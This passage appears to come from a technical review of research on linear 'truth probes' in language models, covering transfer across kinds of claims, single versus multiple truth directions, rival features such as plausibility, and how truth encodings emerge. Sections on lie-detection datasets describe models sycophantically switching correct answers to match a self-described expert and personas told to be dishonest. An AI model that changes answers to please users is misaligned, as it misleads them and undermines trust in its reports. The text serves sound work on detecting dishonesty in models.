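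Probes trained on the new prompts sometimes transferred better. The single-operation arithmetic probe averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2 at layer 25 with bare statements and 1.0 with instructions to judge. The two-operation probe improved from weak transfer to 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in probes trained on counting and tested on F0 to F2. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low regardless of the prompt.

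The change in the directions depends on both the question and the cue to reply, the word "Answer". When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. When they kept "Answer" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or random words, the directions changed, though less than with a real question, and transfer didn't improve in the same way. At the colon, the model is about to say whether the statement is correct, so the probe may be detecting the coming answer rather than a judgement the model makes about any statement it reads.

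### Has the probe failed, or the model?

A truth probe can do badly on hard statements for two reasons. It may have learned a feature that correlates with truth only in easier kinds of claim. Or the model may not have computed whether the hard statements are true, in which case even a perfect truth probe would fail.

Comparing a transferred probe with one trained on the hard task helps tell these apart. On F4, the task's own probe reaches 0.82, so the activations contain information that correlates with the correct label. The F3 probe reaches 0.57 and so achieves only about a fifth of that improvement over guessing (0.07 out of 0.32), which means a linear probe can find most of what it misses. Poulis and colleagues infer that a lack of capability in the model can't explain the failure to transfer.

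That is too strong, because the F4 probe may itself depend on some feature that goes with truth only in F4, in which case the model might still not represent whether the statements are true. The gap between 0.82 and 1 could also come from statements that the model gets wrong. For three-step arithmetic, the model is more likely to be the cause. With the question "Is the following correct?", a probe trained and tested on A3 had an AUROC of only 0.59, so other probes' failures on that task are very weak evidence about what they detect.

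Vicidomini's results show how missing knowledge could lower any probe's score. A logistic probe trained and tested on common facts had an AUROC of 0.989. On a collection with many obscure facts, a new probe trained on that collection reached only 0.854. The model correctly completed only 32% of 200 statements from this collection when given their openings. This is a lower bound on the share of these facts it knows, since a model may know a fact and still continue the sentence in another way.

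The same ambiguity affects negation, even though probes trained on negated statements do very well. At layer 7, such a probe can succeed by detecting the association between city and country and reversing the sign, so its success doesn't show that the model has applied the "not". A probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together can't succeed this way. The small share of $t_G$ at layer 7 suggests that the model has barely begun to combine the fact with the negation by then. If so, a probe trained on affirmative statements that reverses its labels on negated ones at this layer has learned a kind-level feature because there was little else to learn.

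For the harder tasks, one could check the model's own answers and test the probe only on statements that the model classifies correctly. If a probe trained on easier statements still failed on those, the model's own errors would be a much less likely explanation. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers. They acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, and that they looked only at the final position, so the truth value could be represented elsewhere or in a form that no linear probe can read. They tested no reasoning models, which can write out the intermediate steps of a count or calculation before classifying the result.

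## Does one truth direction serve every kind of claim?

A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities may fail on negated ones, and adding negated statements to its training data can fix this. Broader training data might also help with other kinds of claims. Perhaps a model has one direction that separates true from false statements in geography, arithmetic, fiction and ethics, and narrow training fails to find it. Or perhaps each kind of claim has its own direction, and a probe trained on many kinds is several probes added together. Researchers have argued for both views, partly because they measured different things.

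### Forty datasets instead of one

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by reproducing the finding that a probe trained on one dataset can generalize poorly to others. They trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, using activations from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The probe labelled 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on the same eight.

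They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 of those types and tested on the remaining eight datasets, which involved answering questions from memory, summarising news, and completing sentences or stories. Most of the answers came from the datasets or from another model, so the labels record whether a supplied answer is correct. The table gives average accuracy on these eight.

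| Probe | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on the 14 other tasks | Trained on everything, including the test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 54.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Mass-mean | 50.7% | 70.5% | 71.6% |

For the logistic probe, broad training closed about 15 points of the 25-percentage-point gap between narrow training and training on the test datasets themselves. Variety mattered more than the amount of data, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. In Mistral-7b, the mass-mean probe reached 77.1% on tasks left out of training. Liu and colleagues concluded that a universal truth direction may exist.

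Their "direction" is in a vector that combines the outputs of several attention heads, not in the activations of one layer. For each training dataset, they found the one or two heads whose output best separated correct from incorrect answers, and they joined the outputs of all these heads to form the vector. A probe on that vector could use some heads for arithmetic and others for trivia, so its accuracy on the tasks it trained on is weak evidence that those tasks share anything. The 70% accuracy on the left-out tasks is much stronger evidence, because they did not use those tasks to choose the heads.

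### Separate directions for separate tasks

Much of the evidence against a universal direction comes from probes that predict whether a model's *own* answers are correct. A model that encodes Lima's location can represent "Lima is in Egypt" as false. But when a model answers a question wrongly, it often lacks the relevant fact, so its activations may not mark the answer as false. The probe may then have to rely on signs that a mistake is likely, and these could easily differ between recalling a name and doing a sum.

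Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained such probes on ten datasets with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes read the activation at the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7b, probes tested on the dataset they were trained on had an AUROC of 0.85 for trivia and 0.92 for mathematics. Most probes also scored above 0.5 on other datasets. However, each score was the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that got every answer backwards would have counted as perfect.

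Even with that lenient rule, the transferred probes rarely did better than a simple measure of confidence, the lowest output score the model gave any token in its answer. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". Their comparison undermines earlier claims of general transfer, since a probe that had only learned to detect confidence would produce the same scores. But it doesn't show that the tasks have separate directions, because a probe could use a shared direction and still do no better than the model's confidence.

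*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) examines the directions that probes learn on seven question sets, and reports results mainly for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly between those sets and biology or mathematics. When probes were trained on six sets and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially whichever set was held out. A classifier that could send different questions to different non-linear probes did no better.

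They also measured the cosine between the weights of each pair of probes. It was usually below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that large typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so even 0.3 would be a considerable overlap. Pairs of probes with higher cosines did transfer better, but the correlation was 0.59, so the cosine accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

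Another of their tests forced most of each probe's weights to zero and compared which ones remained. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of them. This is also only weak evidence that the probes detect different features, because several entries of an activation may carry the same information. A sparse probe needs only one of those entries, so two probes can detect the same feature through different entries.

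*Correctness Is a Direction* gives a good reason to be careful about inferring from these angles whether a direction found on one kind of claim will work on another. In two small models, the directions for school science questions, exam questions and TruthfulQA had pairwise cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. Yet the science direction chose answers to related exam questions 6 to 20 percentage points more accurately than the model's own probabilities did, though it failed on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes that failure to the science and TruthfulQA directions being nearly at right angles, but the science and exam directions were too.

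### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both camps are partly right. On their hypothesis, a model has truth directions of every degree of generality. Some work for all kinds of claim, some for one kind, and others for several but not all. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using five types of truth:

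| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information", followed by the verdict "This is not wrong." |

The ethical set has 4,000 statements. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four sets, which have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. It made true statements false in several ways, so that no single cue would identify the false ones. For example, it inserted "not", changed a number ("Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes") or swapped a name ("Captain America's real name is Tony Stark"). Ying and colleagues presented each of these statements as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact" and averaged the activations over the whole reply.

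Ying and colleagues also built two datasets meant to separate honesty from ordinary accuracy. The first concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The model answers a multiple-choice question in science or mathematics, then is given the same question by a user who claims expertise and states a preferred answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, they count the new answer as a lie. They pair it with a case in which the same user prefers the model's original answer and the model repeats it.

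The second set, "expectation-inverted", places true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects falsehoods, so a true statement violates that expectation and counts as the lie.

Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from the set it was trained on. Probes also transferred well among the five types of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55 on the two lying sets. In the other direction, a probe trained on sycophancy scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and probes trained on the expectation-inverted set averaged about 0.28 on the five types. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one.

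The probes transfer impressively among the five types, particularly to fiction. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" isn't literally true, because there was no Frodo, but the probes seem to respond to whether the claim is correct in the story. However, a single model wrote four of the five sets, so its false statements could share a quirk of style, a risk Ying and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among these same sets, which somewhat inflates the scores.

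The two lying sets are less relevant to whether truth has a single direction. In the expectation-inverted set, every true statement is labeled "lie", so a perfect probe for plain truth should score 0 and a perfect probe for what the user expects should score 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither. A probe that had learned plain truth from reversed labels would score 0 on the five types, so the probe that scored 0.28 seems to have partly learned plain truth in reverse. It is a bad honesty detector, but it appears to share something with the truth probes.

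The sycophancy set has a different problem, which is that some of its "lies" may not be lies. When a user with a doctorate says the answer is A, that is some evidence for A. If the model changed its answer because of that evidence, it wasn't lying, and a probe that followed the model's current estimate would be right to score the new answer as true. The user also disagreed with the model's first answer in every "lie" and agreed with it in every honest case, so a probe could do very well on this set by detecting disagreement alone.

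### What joint training can and can't show

Ying and colleagues infer from the jointly trained probe's success that the model has a domain-general truth direction, which narrow training failed to find. An invented example shows that this inference isn't valid.

Suppose activations consist of two numbers. For statements of kind A, the first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is always 0. For statements of kind B, the first number is always 0, and the second is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. A probe trained on kind A has weights proportional to (1, 0), so it gives every statement of kind B a score of 0 and has an AUROC of 0.5 on them. A probe trained on both kinds has weights (1, 1), which is the sum of a separate detector for each kind. It gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1, so it separates true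 from false perfectly even though the two kinds have no feature in common.

To find out whether the kinds share a feature, we need a third kind, C, that the probe was not trained on. In the table below, each activation has four numbers. The first three belong to kinds A, B and C respectively, and the fourth is either unused or shared by all three kinds. False statements have the same activations as true ones, but with the signs reversed.

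| | Nothing shared | Fourth number shared |
|---|---|---|
| True statement of kind A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| True statement of kind B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| True statement of kind C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Mass-mean weights from A and B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 2) |
| AUROC on A and B | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC on C | 0.5 | 1 |

The scores on A and B are the same whether or not there is a shared feature. Only the score on C differs.

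The same example undermines an argument for separate directions. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven question sets performed about as well as one made by adding up the weights of the seven separate probes. They take this as confirmation that the directions are roughly orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. But when the fourth number is shared, the separate probes for A and B have weights (2, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 0, 2), and their sum, (2, 2, 0, 4), points in exactly the same direction as the joint probe. Overlapping directions interfere only if their weights conflict, and here both probes give the fourth number the same weight.

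Marks and Tegmark's results include some cases of the third-kind test. They trained probes on "larger than" statements alone, on "smaller than" statements alone, and on both. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier given only the wording of a statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements labelled only 7% of the "smaller than" statements correctly. Yet a probe trained on both labelled 97% of the statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly, compared with 49% for the wording-only classifier. Training on two kinds that seemed to conflict therefore produced a probe that worked on a third, although Spanish vocabulary is the easy test that the plausibility probe also passed.

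The results of Liu and colleagues pass the same test less decisively, with about 70% accuracy on the left-out tasks. For a model's own answers, Azizian and colleagues found that probe performance dropped on left-out question sets, which is evidence against a strong shared direction. The five types of truth pass the test easily, because probes transfer between them even without joint training. But probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets fail it on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

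For the expectation-inverted set, there is a further reason to doubt that joint training found truth, because the joint probe has to score true statements high after "Please tell me a fact" and low after the instruction to pretend. A probe that detected only whether a statement is true could not do both. At best, the joint probe detects whether a statement is what the user has reason to expect, and at worst it is a sum of separate detectors, like (1, 1).

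A similar confusion affects an argument for separate directions. Vicidomini looked for a truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B in two ways, by taking the main axis along which matched true and false statements differ and by fitting an ordinary logistic regression. On his collection with many obscure facts, the main axis had an AUROC of 0.792 and the logistic probe 0.854. When he mixed in TruthfulQA, the main axis fell to 0.638 but the logistic probe only to 0.841. He concludes that the truth direction varies with the material, and that the logistic probe holds up because it can combine directions. But a logistic probe is also a single direction, so the result shows that one direction can handle the mixture reasonably well, and that it isn't the main axis. Finding out whether it reflects a shared feature or a sum of separate ones again requires testing the probe on a kind of claim left out of its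 training.

### Which angle matters

Low cosines between probes are the main geometric evidence for separate directions. Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure because it treats all dimensions equally. Their activations have 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation lies in fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can have a low cosine because their weights differ in directions where the activations hardly vary, and these differences have almost no effect on the probes' classifications.

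They therefore weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For probes with weights $u$ and $v$, the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* is

$$\frac{u^{\top} S\, v}{\sqrt{(u^{\top} S\, u)\,(v^{\top} S\, v)}}$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. If $S$ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary cosine.

Suppose that each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and that two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or about 0.995. The two probes rank almost all statements in the same order because the first number varies much more than the second.

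Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between the two datasets' probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC in a linear fit ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five different data distributions, the Mahalanobis cosine always explained at least 95% of the variation, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

Ying and colleagues say that this geometry explains which probes transfer, but they leave the reason for such a close relationship to future work. Much of the reason is in the formula. A probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so $u^{\top} S\, v$ is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data. The denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, which makes the Mahalanobis cosine the correlation between the two sets of scores. One of these probes was trained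 on statements of the same kind as the test statements and classifies them almost perfectly. A probe whose scores correlate closely with that probe's scores will therefore classify them well too.

So the measure describes transfer more than it explains it. We also can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of claim, because calculating it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples of that kind. But it shows that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate truth directions. Azizian and colleagues and *Correctness Is a Direction* both report ordinary cosines, so their transfer failures still need an explanation beyond the angles.

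### Removing directions one at a time

Deleting information from the activations is a more direct way to count truth directions. Ying and colleagues did this in two ways.

In the first, they trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. Each of the first five directions separated true from false, or honest from dishonest, with high accuracy on every set. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark about insider trading. After removing these five directions and some shared by smaller groups of sets, they trained probes on one set at a time. Most of these probes still worked on their own set but were close to chance on the others.

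This is good evidence for specific directions, since a probe that works on only one set has evidently found a feature of that set. It is weaker evidence for general directions, because joint training produced the "general" directions and each could be a sum of specific ones. Finding five of them doesn't rule this out, because if each kind of claim had several features of its own, there would be several ways to add them together.

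The second experiment retrained the probes after a method called LEACE had deleted whatever a linear probe could use to separate true from false statements of only one type. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, but probes for the other four remained almost perfect on their own sets. If all five types depended on a single direction, the probes for the other four would have failed too. The model therefore has more than one truth direction, even for types of claim where a probe trained on one works almost perfectly on another.

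The retrained probes also transferred to some types and failed on others, and the pattern depended on which type had been erased. Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results. It gave the largest share to subspaces common to between three and six sets, such as one common to ethical, definitional and logical truth. Subspaces confined to one set got comparatively little, and so did those shared by all the sets, even though the fitting procedure favoured wide sharing. It penalised the total size of the subspaces, and a subspace of a given size adds the same penalty however many sets it covers.

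On this evidence, a model may represent the truth of two kinds of claim in more than one way, even when a probe transfers well between them. A probe trained on definitional statements may use a direction shared by several kinds of claim because that direction is the easiest to find, even though others would also work.

### How later training changes the directions

How a model represents truth also depends on its training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, using probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets. On sycophantic answers, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it was 0.74 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily.

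They suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Post-training might instead make a model more sycophantic for some other reason, and its activations for sycophantic answers might change as a result. Comparing the models before and after training can't distinguish between these explanations.

A truth direction can still work after a model is trained further. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one in the original Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary and their negations. The same direction separated 200 other true and false statements in 15 models built on Qwen3-32B, with a median AUROC of 0.96. But at a cut-off that admitted only 1% of the false statements, it recognised only half of the true ones. Liu and colleagues applied their logistic probe from Llama 2 unchanged after fine-tuning the model to judge correctness, and its accuracy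 on the left-out tasks rose from 69.2% to 75.2%. These results concern ordinary factual accuracy, where Ying and colleagues also found that probes transfer well. Post-training seems to change mainly the relation between truth and pleasing the user.

### Which directions the model uses

To test whether the model's answers depend on these directions, Ying and colleagues added multiples of them to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama at layer 15. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same sort, such as another person's name. For each question $q$ they measured

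$$\text{diff}(q) = \log P(a^{+} \mid q) - \log P(a^{-} \mid q)$$

where $a^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a^{-}$ the wrong one. An increase means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly.

Domain-specific directions raised the natural log odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. The general direction lowered the log odds by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by about 0.93. Both effects are very small. They were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model was already confident of the correct answer, so the interventions mostly changed the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes.

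To explain why a direction that separates true from false everywhere would push the model the wrong way, Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones", and that only the specific ones influence the output. The same is true in the toy example, where the probe (1, 1) is a sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

But a superposition alone wouldn't explain the negative sign. If the general direction were a sum of helpful specific ones, steering along it should also help, only less, just as a step of length 1 along (1, 1) still moves an activation 0.71 along (1, 0). At least one component must be harmful. The specific direction for sycophancy is a candidate, because in Ying and colleagues' results it reduced the difference even more than the general direction did. On this account, the "general" direction performs badly on factual questions because it includes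 a component that has little to do with facts. A general direction built only from the five types of truth might steer better, and would be a fairer test of whether the model uses a shared representation of truth.

### Would several directions mean several kinds of truth?

The phrase "multiple, distinct notions of truth" resembles alethic pluralism, the view that truth is a different property in different subject matters. Several truth directions would fit that view, but they would fit the ordinary view that truth is a single property just as well. A model might check a claim about a capital city by retrieving a fact and check a sum by calculating, and each process could leave its own trace in the activations even if both claims are true in the same sense.

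The boundaries found in the experiments also don't match the ones pluralists draw. Pluralists usually separate subjects such as ethics or taste from physical fact. Yet probes transferred well between ethical and empirical statements, and they failed on answers to science questions when the model had changed its answer to match a user's. Azizian and colleagues found a boundary between biology questions and general-knowledge questions, but hardly anybody believes that biology has its own truth property. A more natural explanation is that the questions require different skills, which is how Orgad and colleagues account for most of their own pattern.

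The successful transfer to ethics isn't much of an argument against pluralism either, because the labels in that set record what people generally recognise as wrong. A probe could match those labels by detecting whether a verdict is widely accepted, which is an ordinary empirical fact even if ethical truth is something else.

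## Do probes read truth or something that goes with it?

A direction that separates true from false statements in ethics as well as geography could still track something other than truth. True statements tend to be more probable as text than false ones, more widely believed, and more often printed by reliable sources. A model is also more likely to be right when it is confident. If one of these features correlates with truth in every dataset, a probe that detects it will transfer between datasets just as a truth probe would.

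### Four rivals to truth

Researchers have tested the probability of the text more than any other alternative to truth as the feature that probes read. Marks and Tegmark's control probes, trained on likely and unlikely text, failed on negated statements, so probability alone can't explain a truth probe that succeeds on them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a harsher test, which first shows the model questions with false answers so that it rates a false answer to the next question as more probable than the true one. Another test gives the model a persona that privately holds a false belief, so that statements agreeing with that belief are false. Many probes fail to detect false statements made by personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, and the paper suggests that the probes may be tracking features like probability or agreement with the persona instead of truth.

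Common belief is harder to separate from truth, because most uncontroversial truths are also widely believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses the beliefs of past eras, which are plausible but false. A probe that separates "era-believed" from "era-false" statements is nearly at right angles to the paper's truth probe. The paper acknowledges that the truth probe may still track coherence or likelihood.

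A third possibility is that probes detect what a reliable source would write rather than what is true. Models learn from text, and representing what an encyclopaedia would contain helps a model predict encyclopaedia text, whether or not the model represents anything further about the world.

The model's confidence is a rival explanation for what a truth probe detects only if "confidence" means certainty in either direction, which should be high for both "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru". If it means the probability the model gives that a statement is true, a truth probe can't do better than detect it. A probe that separates the two Lyon statements must detect more than certainty. But certainty is a serious rival when a probe judges the model's own answers, because answers the model is more certain of are more often correct. The confidence that a model states in words may be different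 from both. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction for stated confidence is nearly at right angles to the direction for accuracy. As with the era probe, this is limited evidence, since two probes with a low cosine can still rank statements in much the same order.

### Why labels can't isolate truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better datasets cannot fully solve this problem. A probe is trained to predict labels, and researchers can only label statements whose truth is not in dispute, which excludes "We are morally responsible for our choices" and even "France is hexagonal". The true statements that remain are also verifiable, commonly believed and socially acceptable to assert. A probe could therefore fit the labels by detecting "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" or "accepted by the scientific community". Better data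 can rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence.

Mistakes in the labels may make a probe for common belief do better than a probe for truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which many people believe but which is not clearly true.

The table below shows how a few statements could distinguish between the rival explanations. The probability and certainty entries are guesses about a well-informed model, and a researcher would have to measure the actual values.

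| Statement | True? | Probable as text? | Commonly believed? | Would a reliable source write it? | Is the model certain either way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France. | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lyon is in Peru. | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Humans use only ten percent of their brains. (misconception) | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sharks existed before trees did. (surprising truth) | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
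| Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died. (unverifiable) | nobody knows | no | no | no | no |

The misconception and the surprising truth separate truth from probability and common belief, but not from what a reliable source would write. To separate those, one can compare the claim that Caesar had an even number of hairs with the claim that he had an odd number. Exactly one is true, but the model can't tell which. A probe that detects the model's estimate of truth should put both about halfway between plain truths and plain falsehoods, while a probe that detects what reliable sources write should score both as low as "Lyon is in Peru".

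No labelled dataset can separate truth from present expert consensus, though. That would take a statement on which the experts are wrong, and a researcher who relies on experts would label it wrongly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes a similar point about prompts where the answer the model is told to give is also the true one. Neither fitting a probe to such data nor testing it on more of the same can show which of the two the probe detects, so the test has to include cases where they differ.

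Doing without labels doesn't solve the problem. The method of Burns and colleagues requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one, and it penalises a probe that leaves both near 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that for any statement $x$ and any property $P$, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

A probe can therefore make the two probabilities add up to one by giving $x$ the probability that it is true *and* commonly believed, and giving its negation the probability that $x$ is false *or* not commonly believed. It also avoids the penalty if it is confident in each case whether $x$ is both true and commonly believed. This requires a different rule for negated sentences. If the probe scored both sentences by whether they were true and commonly believed, an obscure truth and its negation would both score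 near zero, and the sum would be far from one. But a probe that can recognise negation could apply two rules, and Levinstein and Herrmann's own unlabelled probes did recognise it.

### How a truth direction could arise

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that a model trained only to predict text learns to mark truth because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text has just called the moon landing a hoax, "the Earth is flat" becomes a more likely continuation. A model that marks which sort of text it is reading can therefore predict the next claim better.

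Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were marked certainly false, and two events from the same article were both marked that way about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. This is weak support, because in annotation schemes of this kind a "false" event is normally one that the text presents as not having happened. An example is the arrest in "Police did not arrest him", a sentence that may well be true. The figures probably show that denials cluster, which doesn't establish that false statements do.

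To study the mechanism, they built an artificial language. Each sequence has four items, $x\ y\ x'\ y'$: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. For example, $x$ could be "the capital of France" and $y$ "Paris". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

The main experiment uses $\rho = 0.99$ and 512 possible attributes. A model that has memorised every fact but ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.99 every time. A model that checks the first pair can do better. If the first attribute is wrong, the second must be random, so each attribute has a probability of 1/512. If the first is right, the second is almost certainly right too.

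In training, a model pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. On a random second attribute that happens to be wrong, the first model pays about 15.6 bits and the second pays 9. Such sequences are rare, so the average saving is small. With a very large number of attributes, it approaches

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

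which is about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$ and a full bit at $\rho = 0.5$.

A model with a single layer can make this check by cancellation. Each subject adds its predicted attribute to the running sum and subtracts itself. Each attribute does the reverse, adding the subject it belongs to and subtracting itself as a prediction. With all of these contributions set to size 1, the sums are:

| | "The capital of France is Paris" | "The capital of France is Rome" |
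|---|---|---|
| From the subject | − France + prediction of Paris | − France + prediction of Paris |
| From the attribute | + France − prediction of Paris | + Italy − prediction of Rome |
| Total | everything cancels, length 0 | four separate terms, length 2 |

A linear probe can't use length alone, because the false pairs surround the true ones and no weighted sum can separate them. But the model next applies normalisation, a standard step that divides each activation by its length. Suppose every activation also contains a fixed entry of 1. For the true pair, the total length is 1, so the entry stays at 1. For the false pair, the length is $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$, so the entry shrinks to about 0.45. A probe can then separate true from false with a cut-off between those values. The division also makes the model's next prediction sharper after a true pair and flatter after a false one, which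 lowers the penalty.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a fuller version, in which the model also learned its own vectors and attention, learning had two phases. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. A linear probe could not separate true from false sequences until about 7,500 batches, when the distinction appeared abruptly. Around the same time, the model stopped predicting a correct second attribute after a wrong first one. This order makes sense because a model can't check a claim against a fact it hasn't learned. The second phase came later when falsehoods were rarer, but it still came when only one sequence in a thousand was random. With no random sequences, the fuller model never developed the distinction.

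Small transformers trained on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, went through the same two phases. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a full-size model, Llama-3-8B, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability it gave the correct language was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that Llama uses the cancellation mechanism, and Ravfogel and colleagues call the small model a proof of concept.

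### The statement or the text around it

In the artificial language, the model has to infer whether the whole sequence is true or false. It starts with a single claim, comparing the first attribute with the one it has memorised, and uses the result to predict the next claim. At the second subject, a probe can already separate true from false sequences, even though the second claim has no attribute yet and so is neither true nor false. The probe's score at that position measures how reliable the text has been so far.

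In this training data, the truth of the first statement and the reliability of the text almost always coincide. One could separate them by placing a true statement after several false ones and reading the activation at the end of the true statement. A probe for the statement's truth should score it as high as usual, while a probe for reliability should score it lower. The Llama experiment doesn't distinguish the two, because it measured how context changed the model's prediction of an attribute, which either kind of direction could affect.

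Schouten and colleagues found that even unrelated premises changed a probe's score, so the score can't depend only on the statement being probed. But when Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations, the probe's scores reversed on questions about the conversation's subject and stayed about the same on general science questions. Scores on both kinds of question should have changed if the probe's direction tracked the reliability of the text as a whole. If the direction tracks reliability, it must do so separately for different subjects.

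"Truth" in the artificial language also means only the attribute that occurs most often with a subject in training, so a misconception repeated often enough would count as true. Even if real models learn their truth direction this way, the theory predicts that a probe would follow what the training text states most often. The theory also gives little reason to expect one direction for all kinds of claim, because the artificial data contain a single relation between subjects and attributes, and each CounterFact model learned from one relation at a time.

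### A third answer: neither

A two-way probe has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model knows nothing about the claim. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) reject the common assumption that truth and falsehood must lie at opposite ends of one axis. They also reject the assumptions that the relevant information is always at the last subword token and that researchers' labels match what a model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned where Bissau is.

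They define three classes by how much support the model's knowledge $K$ gives a statement $\phi$ and its negation. The statement is *true* for the model if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold, *false* if $P(\neg\phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold, and *neither* if both fall short. With thresholds of 0.8, "Bissau is in Congo" would be in the third class for a model that gives it a probability of 0.5. The statement is still false, since "neither" describes the model's information.

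Their datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, in affirmative and negated form. For the third class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because no model can have learned anything about them. Their probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), reads a whole statement as a "bag" of activations, one for each subword token. The training of a detector for true statements has three stages:

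1. A support-vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, learns to separate the most telling tokens in true statements from everything else. It knows the label of each statement but not which tokens matter.
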